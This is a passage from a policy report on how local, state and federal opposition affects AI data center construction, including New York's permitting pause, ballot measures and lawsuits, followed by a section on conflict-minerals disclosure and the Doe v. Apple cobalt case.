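| Air permits for generators | A state or local environmental agency | Fewer or cleaner generators |
| Wetlands and stormwater permits | A state agency, and for some wetlands the US Army Corps of Engineers | A different layout |
| Water and sewer service | Usually a local utility | Cooling that uses less water |

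Even a data center that buys all its electricity usually needs an air permit, because it keeps diesel generators for power cuts.

To get a grid connection, the builder tells the utility how much power it wants and when. Engineers work out whether the new load would overload lines and transformers, and which upgrades it would require. The builder signs an agreement, usually pays a deposit and waits for the utility to do the work. American utilities generally have a legal duty to serve customers in their territory, so they rarely refuse outright, but they can say that the upgrades will take years.

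Local boards have more freedom to say no. An official normally has to issue a building permit if the plans meet the code, but rezoning is discretionary, so the board can decide whether the project would be good for the area.

### What Executive Order 62 pauses

Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62 applies to data centers that use, or could use, at least 50 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its server and cooling, 50 megawatts would run about 36,000 H100s. That many chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than three months, so a site just under the threshold could still do large training runs.

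According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), the state's environmental agency must stop processing discretionary permits for these projects, including permits for wetlands, air, water and stormwater. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a statewide study of how data centers affect energy demand, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. The order sets no deadline for the study. Hochul has said it will take about a year, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

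The order does not affect:

- applications that the agency had already accepted as complete by July 14
- permits from local governments
- data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

A project that needs no discretionary state permit can therefore go ahead, and the more than 130 data centers already in New York can keep running.

The main reason for the order was the cost of expanding the grid. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that data centers had asked the state's grid operator for nearly 12 gigawatts by May 2026, more than 8 of which had joined the queue in 2025. Hochul said that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026).

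The state legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on June 4. According to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), the bill would impose a one-year pause on state permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. It would also create separate electricity and water rates for them. Builders would have to fund benefits for the host community, pay prevailing wages and use American iron and steel, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

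Hochul's staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act. The bill was still awaiting her decision on September 2 (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). The order is weaker than the bill in most respects, but its pause could last longer than the bill's one-year pause if the study runs late.

At least one frontier developer, Anthropic, had plans in the state. It announced in November 2025 that it would build data centers in New York and Texas with the cloud company Fluidstack. Those sites were due to start opening in 2026, so they probably had most of their permits before July. The order matters more for any later data centers that Anthropic or its competitors might have built in New York.

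### Counting the blocked projects

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. The 2025 figures below are from Fortune (2026), those for early 2026 from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), and the latest from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Total value | Average value |
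|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

Fortune (2026) reported in June that the number of active groups opposing data centers had grown from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. Lawmakers in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one.

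The dollar totals are less informative because they combine projects that will never open with projects that may open a few months late. The public summary for the first quarter of 2026 does not separate the two. According to Data Center Watch's first report, opponents blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion from May 2024 to March 2025. If the split was the same in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion and delayed the other $93 billion.

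Some of the blocked projects might never have opened anyway. Builders often look for land before they have a tenant, and may ask several towns or utilities about a single data center. A project can also lose its financing while residents are fighting it, which makes it hard to say what stopped it.

The published totals also don't show how many projects were for frontier developers. The average value suggests that most were not for their largest sites. OpenAI's planned data center near Saline, Michigan, will cost $16 billion and have a capacity of about 1,400 megawatts. At the same cost per megawatt, the average project from the first quarter of 2026 would have a capacity of about 150 megawatts.

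### How people voted

On November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40. They had also favored limits in all six earlier votes that year, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. A vote counts as favoring limits if a measure restricting data centers passed or one supporting them failed.

Of the 27 restrictive measures that passed on November 3, five were full bans and twelve were partial bans, some of which apply only to large data centers. Three were six-month moratoriums. The rest included new zoning rules and requirements that voters approve certain projects. Of the 40 results, nine were non-binding and 21 were in Ohio.

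These votes are not a representative sample of national opinion, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. Still, opponents won 46 of 47 votes, which suggests that a builder should expect to lose almost anywhere they can force a vote.

More local governments have acted since the election. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 10, although it had no applications to build one. In Memphis, where xAI has two large data centers, the city council split 6–6 on an 18-month moratorium in October and then passed a 135-day one.

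The pauses vary a lot in length. Santa Fe County in New Mexico chose 18 months, and Independence County in Arkansas chose a moratorium through 2031. A data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so a pause of four or six months may delay a builder less than a transformer that arrives late.

### Saline, where OpenAI's builder sued and won

In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, voted 4–1 against rezoning land for a large data center. The landowners and the builder, Related Digital, sued the township, arguing that it was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land.

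The township settled in October and let the project go ahead in return for limits on noise and water use and about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and community projects. The payment was less than 0.1% of the project's $16 billion cost. Construction began within weeks of the settlement.

Data Center Watch could reasonably have counted this project as delayed in the autumn of 2025, even though it lost only a few weeks. OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital announced on October 30, after the settlement, that the site was for OpenAI. The township had made its decisions before the public knew that a frontier developer was involved, and the settlement covered only the building and its effects on the township.

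### Has opposition slowed frontier AI?

Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest AI data center doubles about every ten months. At that rate, capacity after *t* months is

capacity = starting capacity × 2<sup>*t*/10</sup>

The largest site would therefore have 2.3 times as much power after a year. A developer whose next site opened a year late would have about 44 percent of the capacity of a competitor that kept to the trend. Local delays to the largest sites could matter a great deal, but those sites have kept growing so far.

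Many data centers open late. In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate found that builders planned to complete 140 projects with a capacity of 16 gigawatts that year. It expected 30 to 50 percent of them to be delayed (Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026)). Up to 11 gigawatts showed no signs of construction yet (Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026)). Sightline blamed limited power, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition, so its estimate does not measure how much of the delay came from opponents.

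The evidence that power constrains developers is better. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in. A power shortage probably means fewer experiments and less capacity for users, even if it does not delay any particular model. Other delays have nothing to do with power or opposition. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that a data center for OpenAI in Denton, Texas, had fallen months behind, partly because of bad weather.

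Developers can also protect their most important work by giving it priority on the computing power they already have. A large training run is likely to come before less urgent uses. Developers can also split a run across several data centers, as Google has done with Gemini models.

Investment has kept growing too. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) reports a forecast of $32 trillion in data center investment by 2050. A forecast that far ahead is little more than a guess, but it indicates investors do not expect local opposition to stop the industry.

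### Where the data centers go instead

A refused project often moves only a short distance, if at all. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. Three months later the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant approved plans for 15 more Microsoft data centers. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a project linked to Amazon. The builder kept the site, which is outside the city limits, and redesigned the project to use much less water for cooling.

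Some towns have passed moratoriums after developers showed interest in nearby sites. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota, and Harpersville, Alabama, adopted one after builders approached its neighbors (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). If enough towns do this, each refusal will make it harder for developers to find another site.

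States can close off more land at once, and Texas may be the most important state to do so because it has attracted some of the largest AI data centers. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new grid connections for data centers until the state completed an audit. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) treats the Texas pause as part of a wider trend. A company leaving New York would normally have considered Texas. But the pause also makes on-site generation more attractive, so some projects may go ahead with their own gas turbines.

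Singapore's halt on new data centers lasted until 2022, and the first round of approvals after it, in 2023, came to about 80 megawatts. Meanwhile, just across the border, Johor, Malaysia, went from about 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021 to a 2024 total above 1,300 megawatts that included sites planned or under construction.

Johor also has cheaper land, and demand for AI was rising everywhere, so some of this growth would have happened without the pause. But the speed of the change and Johor's position next to Singapore make displacement the most likely explanation for much of it.

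The Irish grid operator's freeze around Dublin did not apply to data centers that already had connection agreements. They continued to expand, and data centers' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024. New York's order similarly exempts projects with complete applications, so its full effect may take years to appear.

American developers could also build more abroad, and OpenAI already plans a large site in the United Arab Emirates. But moving to another county or state is usually easier, because developers building abroad would need export licenses for chips in some countries and would still have to find power.

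### What residents ask for and what they get

People who oppose data centers mostly object to local costs:

- **Electricity bills.** A utility that builds new lines for a data center may recover part of the cost from all its customers. In July 2026 New Jersey passed a law creating a separate process for setting data centers' rates (readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026)). New York is considering a fund for grid improvements that data center companies would pay into.
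- **Water.** Some cooling systems evaporate large amounts of it. Tucson's refusal led the builder to choose a different system.
- **Noise.** Fans and generators can run day and night. Towns can set noise limits, as Saline Township did in its settlement.
- **Taxes.** Many states and towns offer tax breaks to attract data centers. Voters in Perry, Ohio, decided that companies seeking certain tax incentives must give the community financial guarantees.
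- **A say in the decision.** Officials often sign nondisclosure agreements before residents hear about a project. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 20 megawatts.

The complaint about bills is partly disputed. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that from 2019 to 2024, electricity prices generally rose less in states where demand grew faster. A new customer can lower other customers' bills by sharing the grid's fixed costs, but only while the grid has spare capacity. In the region that includes New Jersey, the independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of one year's increase in capacity costs to data centers. The residents' argument is therefore strongest where demand has outgrown supply, which is also where builders wait longest for a connection.

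Frontier developers have responded to these complaints. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates that cover the cost of supplying it, to replenish more water than it uses and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. In February Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centers need and to cover any resulting increase in consumers' bills. Opposition to data centers was probably the main reason for this change in conduct. The promises cost money, but neither company's promises require it to build or release its models differently.

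### The bill that tied a pause to AI safety

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium with a much broader aim. In an announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, they described it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity." The bill's findings quote Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, on the chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

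The text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and do not threaten "the future of humanity"
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies are in place to prevent it from displacing them
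- new data centers do not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and affected communities can reject them.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

The bill defines an AI data center as one that develops or runs AI models at scale. The definition also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Those features are common in AI data centers and less common in ordinary ones, so the bill would interfere less with hospitals and banks than a ban based on size alone.

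It would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers in any country without comparable laws, in case developers try to move abroad. Few countries would qualify for these exports. Even the EU, whose AI Act requires developers to test their models, does not make them wait for government approval before a release.

This is the clearest attempt to use data centers to influence how developers release AI. It is not quite conditionality in the first section's sense, because only Congress could end the moratorium, and a developer could not end it by testing its own models. The pressure on developers would be political, since companies that wanted to build data centers would have a strong reason to support a safety law, or at least to stop opposing one.

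Existing data centers would keep running, so developers could still train and release models without any new tests until Congress acted. But they could not add or upgrade sites, and because capacity normally doubles every ten months, the shortfall would grow quickly. The bill could therefore put more pressure on developers than any local ban.

A Congress willing to pass a nationwide moratorium would probably have the votes to require safety approval directly. The economist Matt Hasan called such a moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response" in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Supporters could answer that Congress may need years to write detailed safety rules but could order a halt at once.

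The bill has made little progress. The Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance when its sponsors introduced it (PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026)), and PolicySoup's *S. 4214 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists it as still in the Senate Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

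Other politicians have proposed narrower pauses. Senator Raphael Warnock called for a statewide moratorium in Georgia after visiting the proposed site of an OpenAI data center there in August 2026. He would exempt projects that do not raise bills, pollute or involve secret deals. After the midterm elections, the Republican senator Josh Hawley urged his party to support a moratorium too. Hawley is also investigating OpenAI over the behavior of its AI agents, but the data center bill he introduced in February deals with electricity costs. It would require data centers to have their own source of power, which could lead to more disputes over gas turbines.

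### Lawsuits against the bans

Companies have begun to challenge local restrictions in court. Many claim that a moratorium violates their constitutional right to due process, especially if a local government adopted it to stop one project (Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*). Others invoke *vested rights*, the principle that a government cannot take back a permit once the builder has spent substantial money relying on it.

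A case in Trenton, Ohio, will test this principle. The real estate company Prologis is building a 250-megawatt data center there, reportedly for Amazon. In November 2026 about 80 percent of voters approved a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that Prologis sued nine days after the vote. The company says the city had approved the project in 2025 and that it has already spent more than $42 million.

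Prologis appears to have a good case, since it received its zoning certificate almost a year before the vote. Residents argue that the city should have consulted them before issuing the certificate. If Prologis wins, the ban would still apply to later projects. Officials in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, avoided a similar dispute by judging a project under the rules in force when the company submitted its plans.

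Results elsewhere are mixed:

- In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a company's challenge to a moratorium, though the company can file again (Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*).
- In Logan County, Illinois, the county's own lawyer declared a 12-month moratorium invalid, which allowed a $5 billion project to go forward for review (Olsen (2026), in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*).
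- In Georgia, a company is suing DeKalb County for $30 million. It claims that the county promised it could build and then imposed a moratorium (WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026)).
- In north Texas, counties that tried to limit data centers have faced legal threats from builders (Arauz Peña (2026), in *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats*). Texas counties have little power over zoning, so they are in a weak position.

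A company's lawsuit can be effective even if the company might lose, because a long trial may cost more than a rural township's yearly budget. Saline Township settled within weeks.

New York's order may face challenges too. Davis Wright Tremaine identifies several open questions, including whether a governor can suspend permits without legislation and whether companies that have already invested have vested rights. A state can afford to defend itself, so a company would gain less by threatening to sue New York than by threatening to sue a township.

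### Can Washington override the bans?

President Trump has said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor." His administration has tried to speed up construction, but it has limited power over local zoning. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to simplify federal permits for data centers and offer federal land, where local zoning generally does not apply. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked federal energy regulators to write rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts directly to the transmission grid. Such rules could speed up some connections, but builders would still need a site.

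In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. But the draft was to leave state laws on data center infrastructure alone, apart from general permitting reforms. Trump also supported a bill from the Republican senator Jon Husted that would have made technology companies pay for the power plants and grid upgrades they need, but it stalled in the Senate.

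These choices suggest that the administration sees the political risk of forcing data centers on towns, many of which vote Republican. It could still claim that a particular site is essential to national security, as it did in Mississippi. But stopping one lawsuit would be easier than overriding hundreds of local zoning decisions.

### How much leverage a town has

A town can refuse a frontier developer's data center, but the developer can usually find another site. Finding one becomes harder as more towns and states adopt restrictions, and pauses in both New York and Texas are more serious than anything a single county could do. Even so, developers that already have land and permits can keep building, and restrictions on new sites may protect them from competitors that have neither.

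Zoning boards can single out one project, but they often do not know who will use it. The applicant is usually a builder, and nondisclosure agreements may hide the tenant's name, in which case residents do not know which company to make demands of. Refusing a site also takes too long to affect a model already in training.

Local governments already attach conditions to data center permits, and builders comply by changing cooling systems, reducing noise and paying for upgrades. But a zoning board would have trouble defending a condition requiring AI safety testing in court, because its authority is over land use.

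A state legislature has wider powers. In December 2025 New York passed the RAISE Act, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislature could make compliance with that law a condition of state permits for those developers' data centers. Neither Hochul's order nor the legislature's data center bill does this.

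## Conflict-minerals disclosure and the cobalt suit against technology companies

Since 2014, many companies listed in the United States have had to report whether certain metals in their products may come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) or its neighbors, but most still cannot tell. In 2019, Congolese cobalt miners sued Alphabet, Microsoft and three other technology companies. They lost in 2024, when an appeals court treated the companies as ordinary buyers.

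A town that refuses a data center is dealing with the developer's builder or landlord. A mine is several more companies away.

### The metals in AI hardware

| Metal | Main uses in a data center | Covered by the US reporting rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Tantalum | Capacitors on circuit boards; a thin barrier around the copper wires inside chips | Yes |
| Tin | Solder that holds chips and other parts on their boards | Yes |
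| Tungsten | Tiny plugs that connect a chip's transistors to its wiring | Yes |
| Gold | Plating on connectors and contacts | Yes |
| Cobalt | Some lithium-ion backup batteries; thin layers in some chip wiring | No |
| Copper | Wiring in chips, cables and power equipment | No |

The rule also leaves out gallium, germanium and rare earths, for which China requires export licenses.

Backup batteries keep servers running until the generators start. Many of them are lead-acid or lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no cobalt, so a data center's owner can avoid cobalt in them fairly easily. The tantalum in the chips is harder to avoid.

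### Seven sales from the mine to the developer

Tantalum comes from an ore called coltan. A typical route to an AI developer has seven steps:

1. Miners dig the ore with hand tools and sell it to a local trader.
2. The trader sells it to an exporter, who cleans it and ships it abroad. Smugglers may take it to Rwanda first.
3. The exporter sells it to a smelter, often in China, which extracts the tantalum and makes it into powder.
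4. The smelter sells the powder to a capacitor maker. The company presses it into porous pellets and grows a thin insulating layer on them, so that each can store electric charge.
5. The capacitor maker sells to a server manufacturer, which solders the capacitors onto circuit boards to steady the power supply.
6. The manufacturer sells the server to a cloud company.
7. The cloud company rents it to the developer.

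Ore dealers, parts distributors and separate board makers can add more steps. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in *Conflict Minerals* (2024) that some electronic components go back and forth between two or three factories before they move on.

Attempts to trace a metal back to its mine are most likely to fail at the smelter, because smelters combine ore from many places and nobody can tell from the refined metal which mine it came from. The soy traders had an easier task, because the field was still visible by satellite after the harvest. Smelters are also a chokepoint, since relatively few of them process these metals, and most attempts to clean up the trade concentrate on them.

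The mines around Rubaya, in eastern DRC, supply roughly 15 percent of the world's coltan. M23, an armed group backed by the Rwandan military, took control of them in 2024, and UN experts estimated that it collected about $800,000 a month by taxing the trade. In June 2026 an investigation alleged that smuggled minerals tied to M23 were reaching well-known brands through their suppliers, as reported in Canadian Mining Journal's *Conflict coltan from Congo linked to Sony, Microsoft, Nvidia supply chains* (2026). Because smelters mix minerals from different sources, it would be nearly impossible to prove that any particular Nvidia server contains metal from Rubaya.

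### What Section 1502 requires

Congress included Section 1502 in the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform act to reduce armed groups' income from minerals. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, wrote the rule implementing it in 2012. The rule applies to companies that file reports with the SEC and need tantalum, tin, tungsten or gold for a product that they make or hire someone to make. The SEC's *Disclosing the Use of Conflict Minerals* (2012) explains that a company must have some influence over the manufacturing, and that putting its logo on someone else's generic product is not enough.

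A covered company proceeds as follows:

1. It makes a good-faith inquiry into which countries the metals came from. In practice, it usually sends its suppliers a standard questionnaire, and they question their own suppliers until someone can name the smelters.
2. If it has reason to believe that the metals may come from the DRC or nine adjoining countries, and may not be scrap, it has to investigate their source and route. Most companies check the smelters' names against a list of those that have passed an audit.
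3. It files its findings with the SEC and publishes them on its website.

The company does not have to stop buying anything. Kavanagh points out in *US conflict minerals law not reducing war in Congo, GAO says* that even if the company discovers that its purchases supported conflict, it only has to report this. Supporters hoped that customers and investors would react to the reports.

The US government applies a stricter rule where its own security is at stake. From January 1, 2027, federal regulations forbid the defense industry and other manufacturers to buy tantalum, tungsten and several other materials from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. But Scheyder and Renshaw (2026), in *Trump may need to allow Chinese minerals as US industry struggles*, report that American miners and processors are not ready to replace the Chinese supply. Even a ban may therefore not stop these purchases.

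### The ruling on labels

The original rule also required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free.'" The National Association of Manufacturers sued, and in April 2014 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, held that this requirement violated the constitutional right to free speech but left the rest of the rule in place.

The same three judges reconsidered the question because the full court, in a case about meat labels, had given the government more freedom to require factual disclosures. In August 2015 they upheld their ruling two to one. The majority held that this freedom applied to advertising and point-of-sale labels, not to reports for investors, and also doubted that the statement was purely factual. Judge Raymond Randolph had written in 2014 that the statement conveyed "moral responsibility for the Congo war." Judge Sri Srinivasan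 dissented, arguing that the law defined the phrase and that companies could explain it to readers.

The decision covered only a few words, but they were the ones a shopper was most likely to notice. It also led to weaker enforcement. In April 2017 the SEC's staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the second step, the investigation of source and route. That was still their position when the law firm Skadden published *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026). The staff's position does not bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still act against a company.

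The number of companies filing reports fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose to 1,017 in 2023. Mergers explain part of the decline, and people in the industry told GAO that some companies expected no punishment for not filing.

### How few companies can trace their metals

Yong Kim and Gerald Davis (2016) studied the first reports, which more than 1,300 companies filed in 2014. Almost 80 percent of the companies could not determine which country their minerals came from, and only 1 percent could confidently certify their products as conflict-free. Companies with larger and more dispersed supply chains did worse.

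GAO has since examined samples of later filings. GAO (2016) covers those from 2015, and GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report covers 2022.

| Year of filing | Investigated but could not determine the origin | Could not say whether armed groups benefited |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 67% | About 97% |
| 2022 | 53% | – |
| 2023 | 62% | About 85% |

The percentages are shares of the companies that investigated further, so they are not directly comparable with Kim and Davis's figures. The 2023 sample has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points either way, so the differences in the middle column may be due to chance. More companies could answer the question about armed groups in 2023 than in 2015, but every company that answered said that no armed group had benefited. A company that found otherwise has an obvious reason to report that it does not know.

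Honest companies also have trouble tracing their metals. In 2023 an estimated 43 percent of filers said suppliers had sent incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some suppliers list the metals in everything they make, not just in the parts the company bought. Smelters treat the origin of their ore as a trade secret, so an audit program may give buyers only a combined list of countries for all its members. Apple, which has far more purchasing power than most filers, says it "cannot always determine the countries of origin" of metals in particular parts, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's latest conflict mineral report contradicts previous complaints over their use*.

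### Violence and infant deaths

GAO also tested whether the rule had made eastern DRC safer. It used records of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians from July 2004 to December 2022. It compared how violence changed after July 2010, when Dodd-Frank became law, in the territories most exposed to the rule and in less exposed ones. The model controlled for lasting differences between territories, region-wide events, mineral prices and rainfall.

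It found no decrease in violence, and violence became more likely in exposed territories with gold mines. On average, the chance of at least one violent event in a month rose by 43 to 95 percent over its earlier level. A separate analysis found that the rule probably had no effect on violence in neighboring countries.

Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt reached a similar result in 2018 with data up to 2015. They estimated that in territories with an average number of gold mines, Dodd-Frank increased battles by 44 percent, looting by 51 percent and violence against civilians by 28 percent. Armed groups that had funded themselves with tin or tantalum probably moved to gold, which is easier to carry, melt and smuggle. Much of Congo's gold also goes to jewelry markets in the Middle East and Asia, where buyers don't report to the SEC. The soy moratorium caused the same kind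 of displacement, but with less deadly consequences.

Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea (2016) used a household survey, in which mothers gave the dates of their children's births and deaths, to compare villages near the regulated mines with other villages before and after the law. Near the mines, the probability that a baby would die before its first birthday rose by at least 143 percent, from 60 deaths per 1,000 births to about 146. Mothers there also seemed to use less health care, which suggests that lost mining income was part of the cause. Jeffrey Bloem (2023), whose study GAO summarizes, found 42 to 51 percent fewer workers at tantalum, tin and tungsten mines.

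It is hard to say how much of this harm the American law caused. In September 2010, two months after Dodd-Frank passed, Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces for six months. Smelters then began refusing ore from the region unless it came with documents that hardly any mine could provide. The studies of the early years measure the combined effect of the law, the ban and the smelters' refusals. The ban cannot easily explain increases that lasted until 2015, but the M23 rebellion of 2012 and 2013 might explain some of them. The estimate of infant deaths is the least certain, because it covers only a few years and a rare event. The SEC also disputed parts of GAO's method, but GAO's adjustments did not materially change its findings.

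Still, none of these studies found less violence overall, and they agree that it moved toward gold.

### What defenders of the law can show

Supporters answer that violence is the wrong measure. A fairer test is whether armed groups in eastern DRC still make money from the regulated metals. They also tax roads and crops, sell timber and kidnap people for ransom, and many formed because of ethnic or political grievances. Experts told GAO they would not expect a disclosure rule alone to reduce violence meaningfully.

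The law has a better record there. In 2023 an estimated 79 percent of filers used data from programs that audit smelters, and one company reported dropping every smelter that failed to meet the standard. Inspectors at the mines seal ore from approved sites in tagged bags. One tagging organization recorded 1,613 alleged incidents in one year, from missing paperwork to shootings, and classed 159 as highly serious. The State Department reported in 2017 that such programs had reduced armed groups' presence at tantalum, tin and tungsten mines. Bok Baik and colleagues (2024) found that after companies began filing, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of these mines but more likely in territories with an average number of gold mines.

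The International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research group, visited 829 mines between 2021 and 2023. Armed groups, soldiers or criminal networks interfered at 55 percent of the gold mines and 35 percent of the other mines. The gap is consistent with the defenders' account, though it may predate the law.

These gains have not lasted everywhere. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used tagging program had let through ore from unapproved mines, including some that armed groups occupied. UN experts said that checks in one important mining territory in North Kivu had collapsed by late 2023. Rwanda's recorded tantalum exports rose by 50 percent in 2023. The audits seem to have changed how smelters and their suppliers behaved while the Congolese state had some control over the mines, but buyers' questionnaires could not keep the armed group M23 out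 of them.

In June 2026 two senior Republicans in Congress asked President Trump to end the rule, or at least revise or waive it. The letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2026) cites an estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance. The $709 million comes to a little over $500,000 for each company that filed in 2014, an amount large technology companies would hardly notice. The letter's more serious complaint is that many companies avoided the region altogether, which created an "Africa-free" market rather than a conflict-free one, and that Chinese companies took their place.

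Trump has not publicly acted on the request. The law allows him to have the requirements waived for up to two years if he decides this is in the interest of national security.

### Doe v. Apple

Cobalt is not a conflict mineral under Section 1502, and only 42 of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 mentioned checking where their cobalt came from. Congo mines most of the world's supply, some of it by hand in tunnels that collapse.

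In 2019 sixteen people sued Apple, Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla in Washington. They were former child miners who had suffered terrible injuries, or relatives representing children who had. As Clifford Chance's *Testing the US Trafficking Victims Protection Act* (2021) explains, they did not say that the companies owned or ran the mines. They relied on a US law against human trafficking, which lets victims sue anyone who

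- knowingly benefits
- from taking part in a venture
- that it knew or should have known was using forced labor or trafficking.

The miners described the whole cobalt supply chain as one venture. They argued that the companies profited from cheap cobalt and had known for years how children mined it.

A trial judge dismissed the suit in November 2021, and the D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld the dismissal in March 2024. The appeals judges accepted that the miners had a real injury and could sue for damages. But they read "venture" in its ordinary sense, as an undertaking whose members share risks and possible gains. The technology companies had bought "an unspecified amount of cobalt" from suppliers but had not invested in the mines, shared the profits or controlled the work. The suit failed even if the companies knew about the abuses, because knowledge alone did not amount to participation.

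American courts have let trafficking victims sue motel owners who rented rooms to traffickers they dealt with personally. A phone maker's relationship with a mining tunnel in Congo is much more distant, so the ruling seems a reasonable reading of the statute, although it leaves the miners without a remedy against the companies with the most money. The miners had not sued the suppliers in the case, which included Glencore and Zhejiang Huayou Cobalt.

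The miners' lawyer, Terry Collingsworth, said the decision gave companies "a strong incentive to avoid any transparency with their suppliers," according to The Fiji Times' *US court sides with Apple, Tesla, other tech companies over child labor*. He is partly right, because a company that paid to make a mine safer and then bought its cobalt might look more like a partner in a venture than one that bought from a dealer and asked nothing. But asking a supplier where it gets its cobalt would not by itself make a company part of a venture.

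The court also held that the miners could not seek an injunction, as Justia's *Doe v. Apple Inc* (2024) notes, so even if they had won, they would have received money but no order changing how the companies bought cobalt. In July 2025 the same court rejected a trafficking suit against chocolate companies because the plaintiffs, who had worked on cocoa farms in Côte d'Ivoire, could not plausibly connect the companies to those farms. Victims thus have to trace goods through the same middlemen who prevent the companies' own investigators from tracing them.

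### Complaints against Apple in Europe and Washington

In December 2024, Congo's government filed criminal complaints in France and Belgium against Apple's local subsidiaries, accusing them of using minerals that armed groups had stolen and smuggled, and of misleading customers about it. Apple denied this and said it had already told its suppliers to stop buying the four conflict minerals from Congo and Rwanda. French prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence, but the Belgian investigation was still open in late 2025.

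Apple's instruction to its suppliers is the clearest change of conduct in any of these disputes, but the complaints may not have prompted it, since violence in the region was already rising and Congo's lawyers had already issued warnings before they were filed. Similar withdrawals after 2010 put miners out of work.

In November 2025 Collingsworth's organization, International Rights Advocates, sued Apple again, now under Washington's consumer protection law. It named three Chinese smelters that it said had processed smuggled coltan. The consumer protection claim avoids the problem in *Doe v. Apple*, since a company can mislead its customers without joining a venture. But the suit seeks an order against deceptive marketing, which Apple could comply with by changing what it says about its metals.

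### Europe's due-diligence law shrinks

On paper, the European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 went further than Section 1502. It requires large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains and to act on what they find. Business groups complained about the cost, and the EU delayed the directive in April 2025 and narrowed it in February 2026.

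| | As adopted in 2024 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in revenue | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |
| Foreign companies covered | More than €450 million in EU revenue | More than €1.5 billion |
| Victims' claims for damages | A common EU rule | Left to national law |
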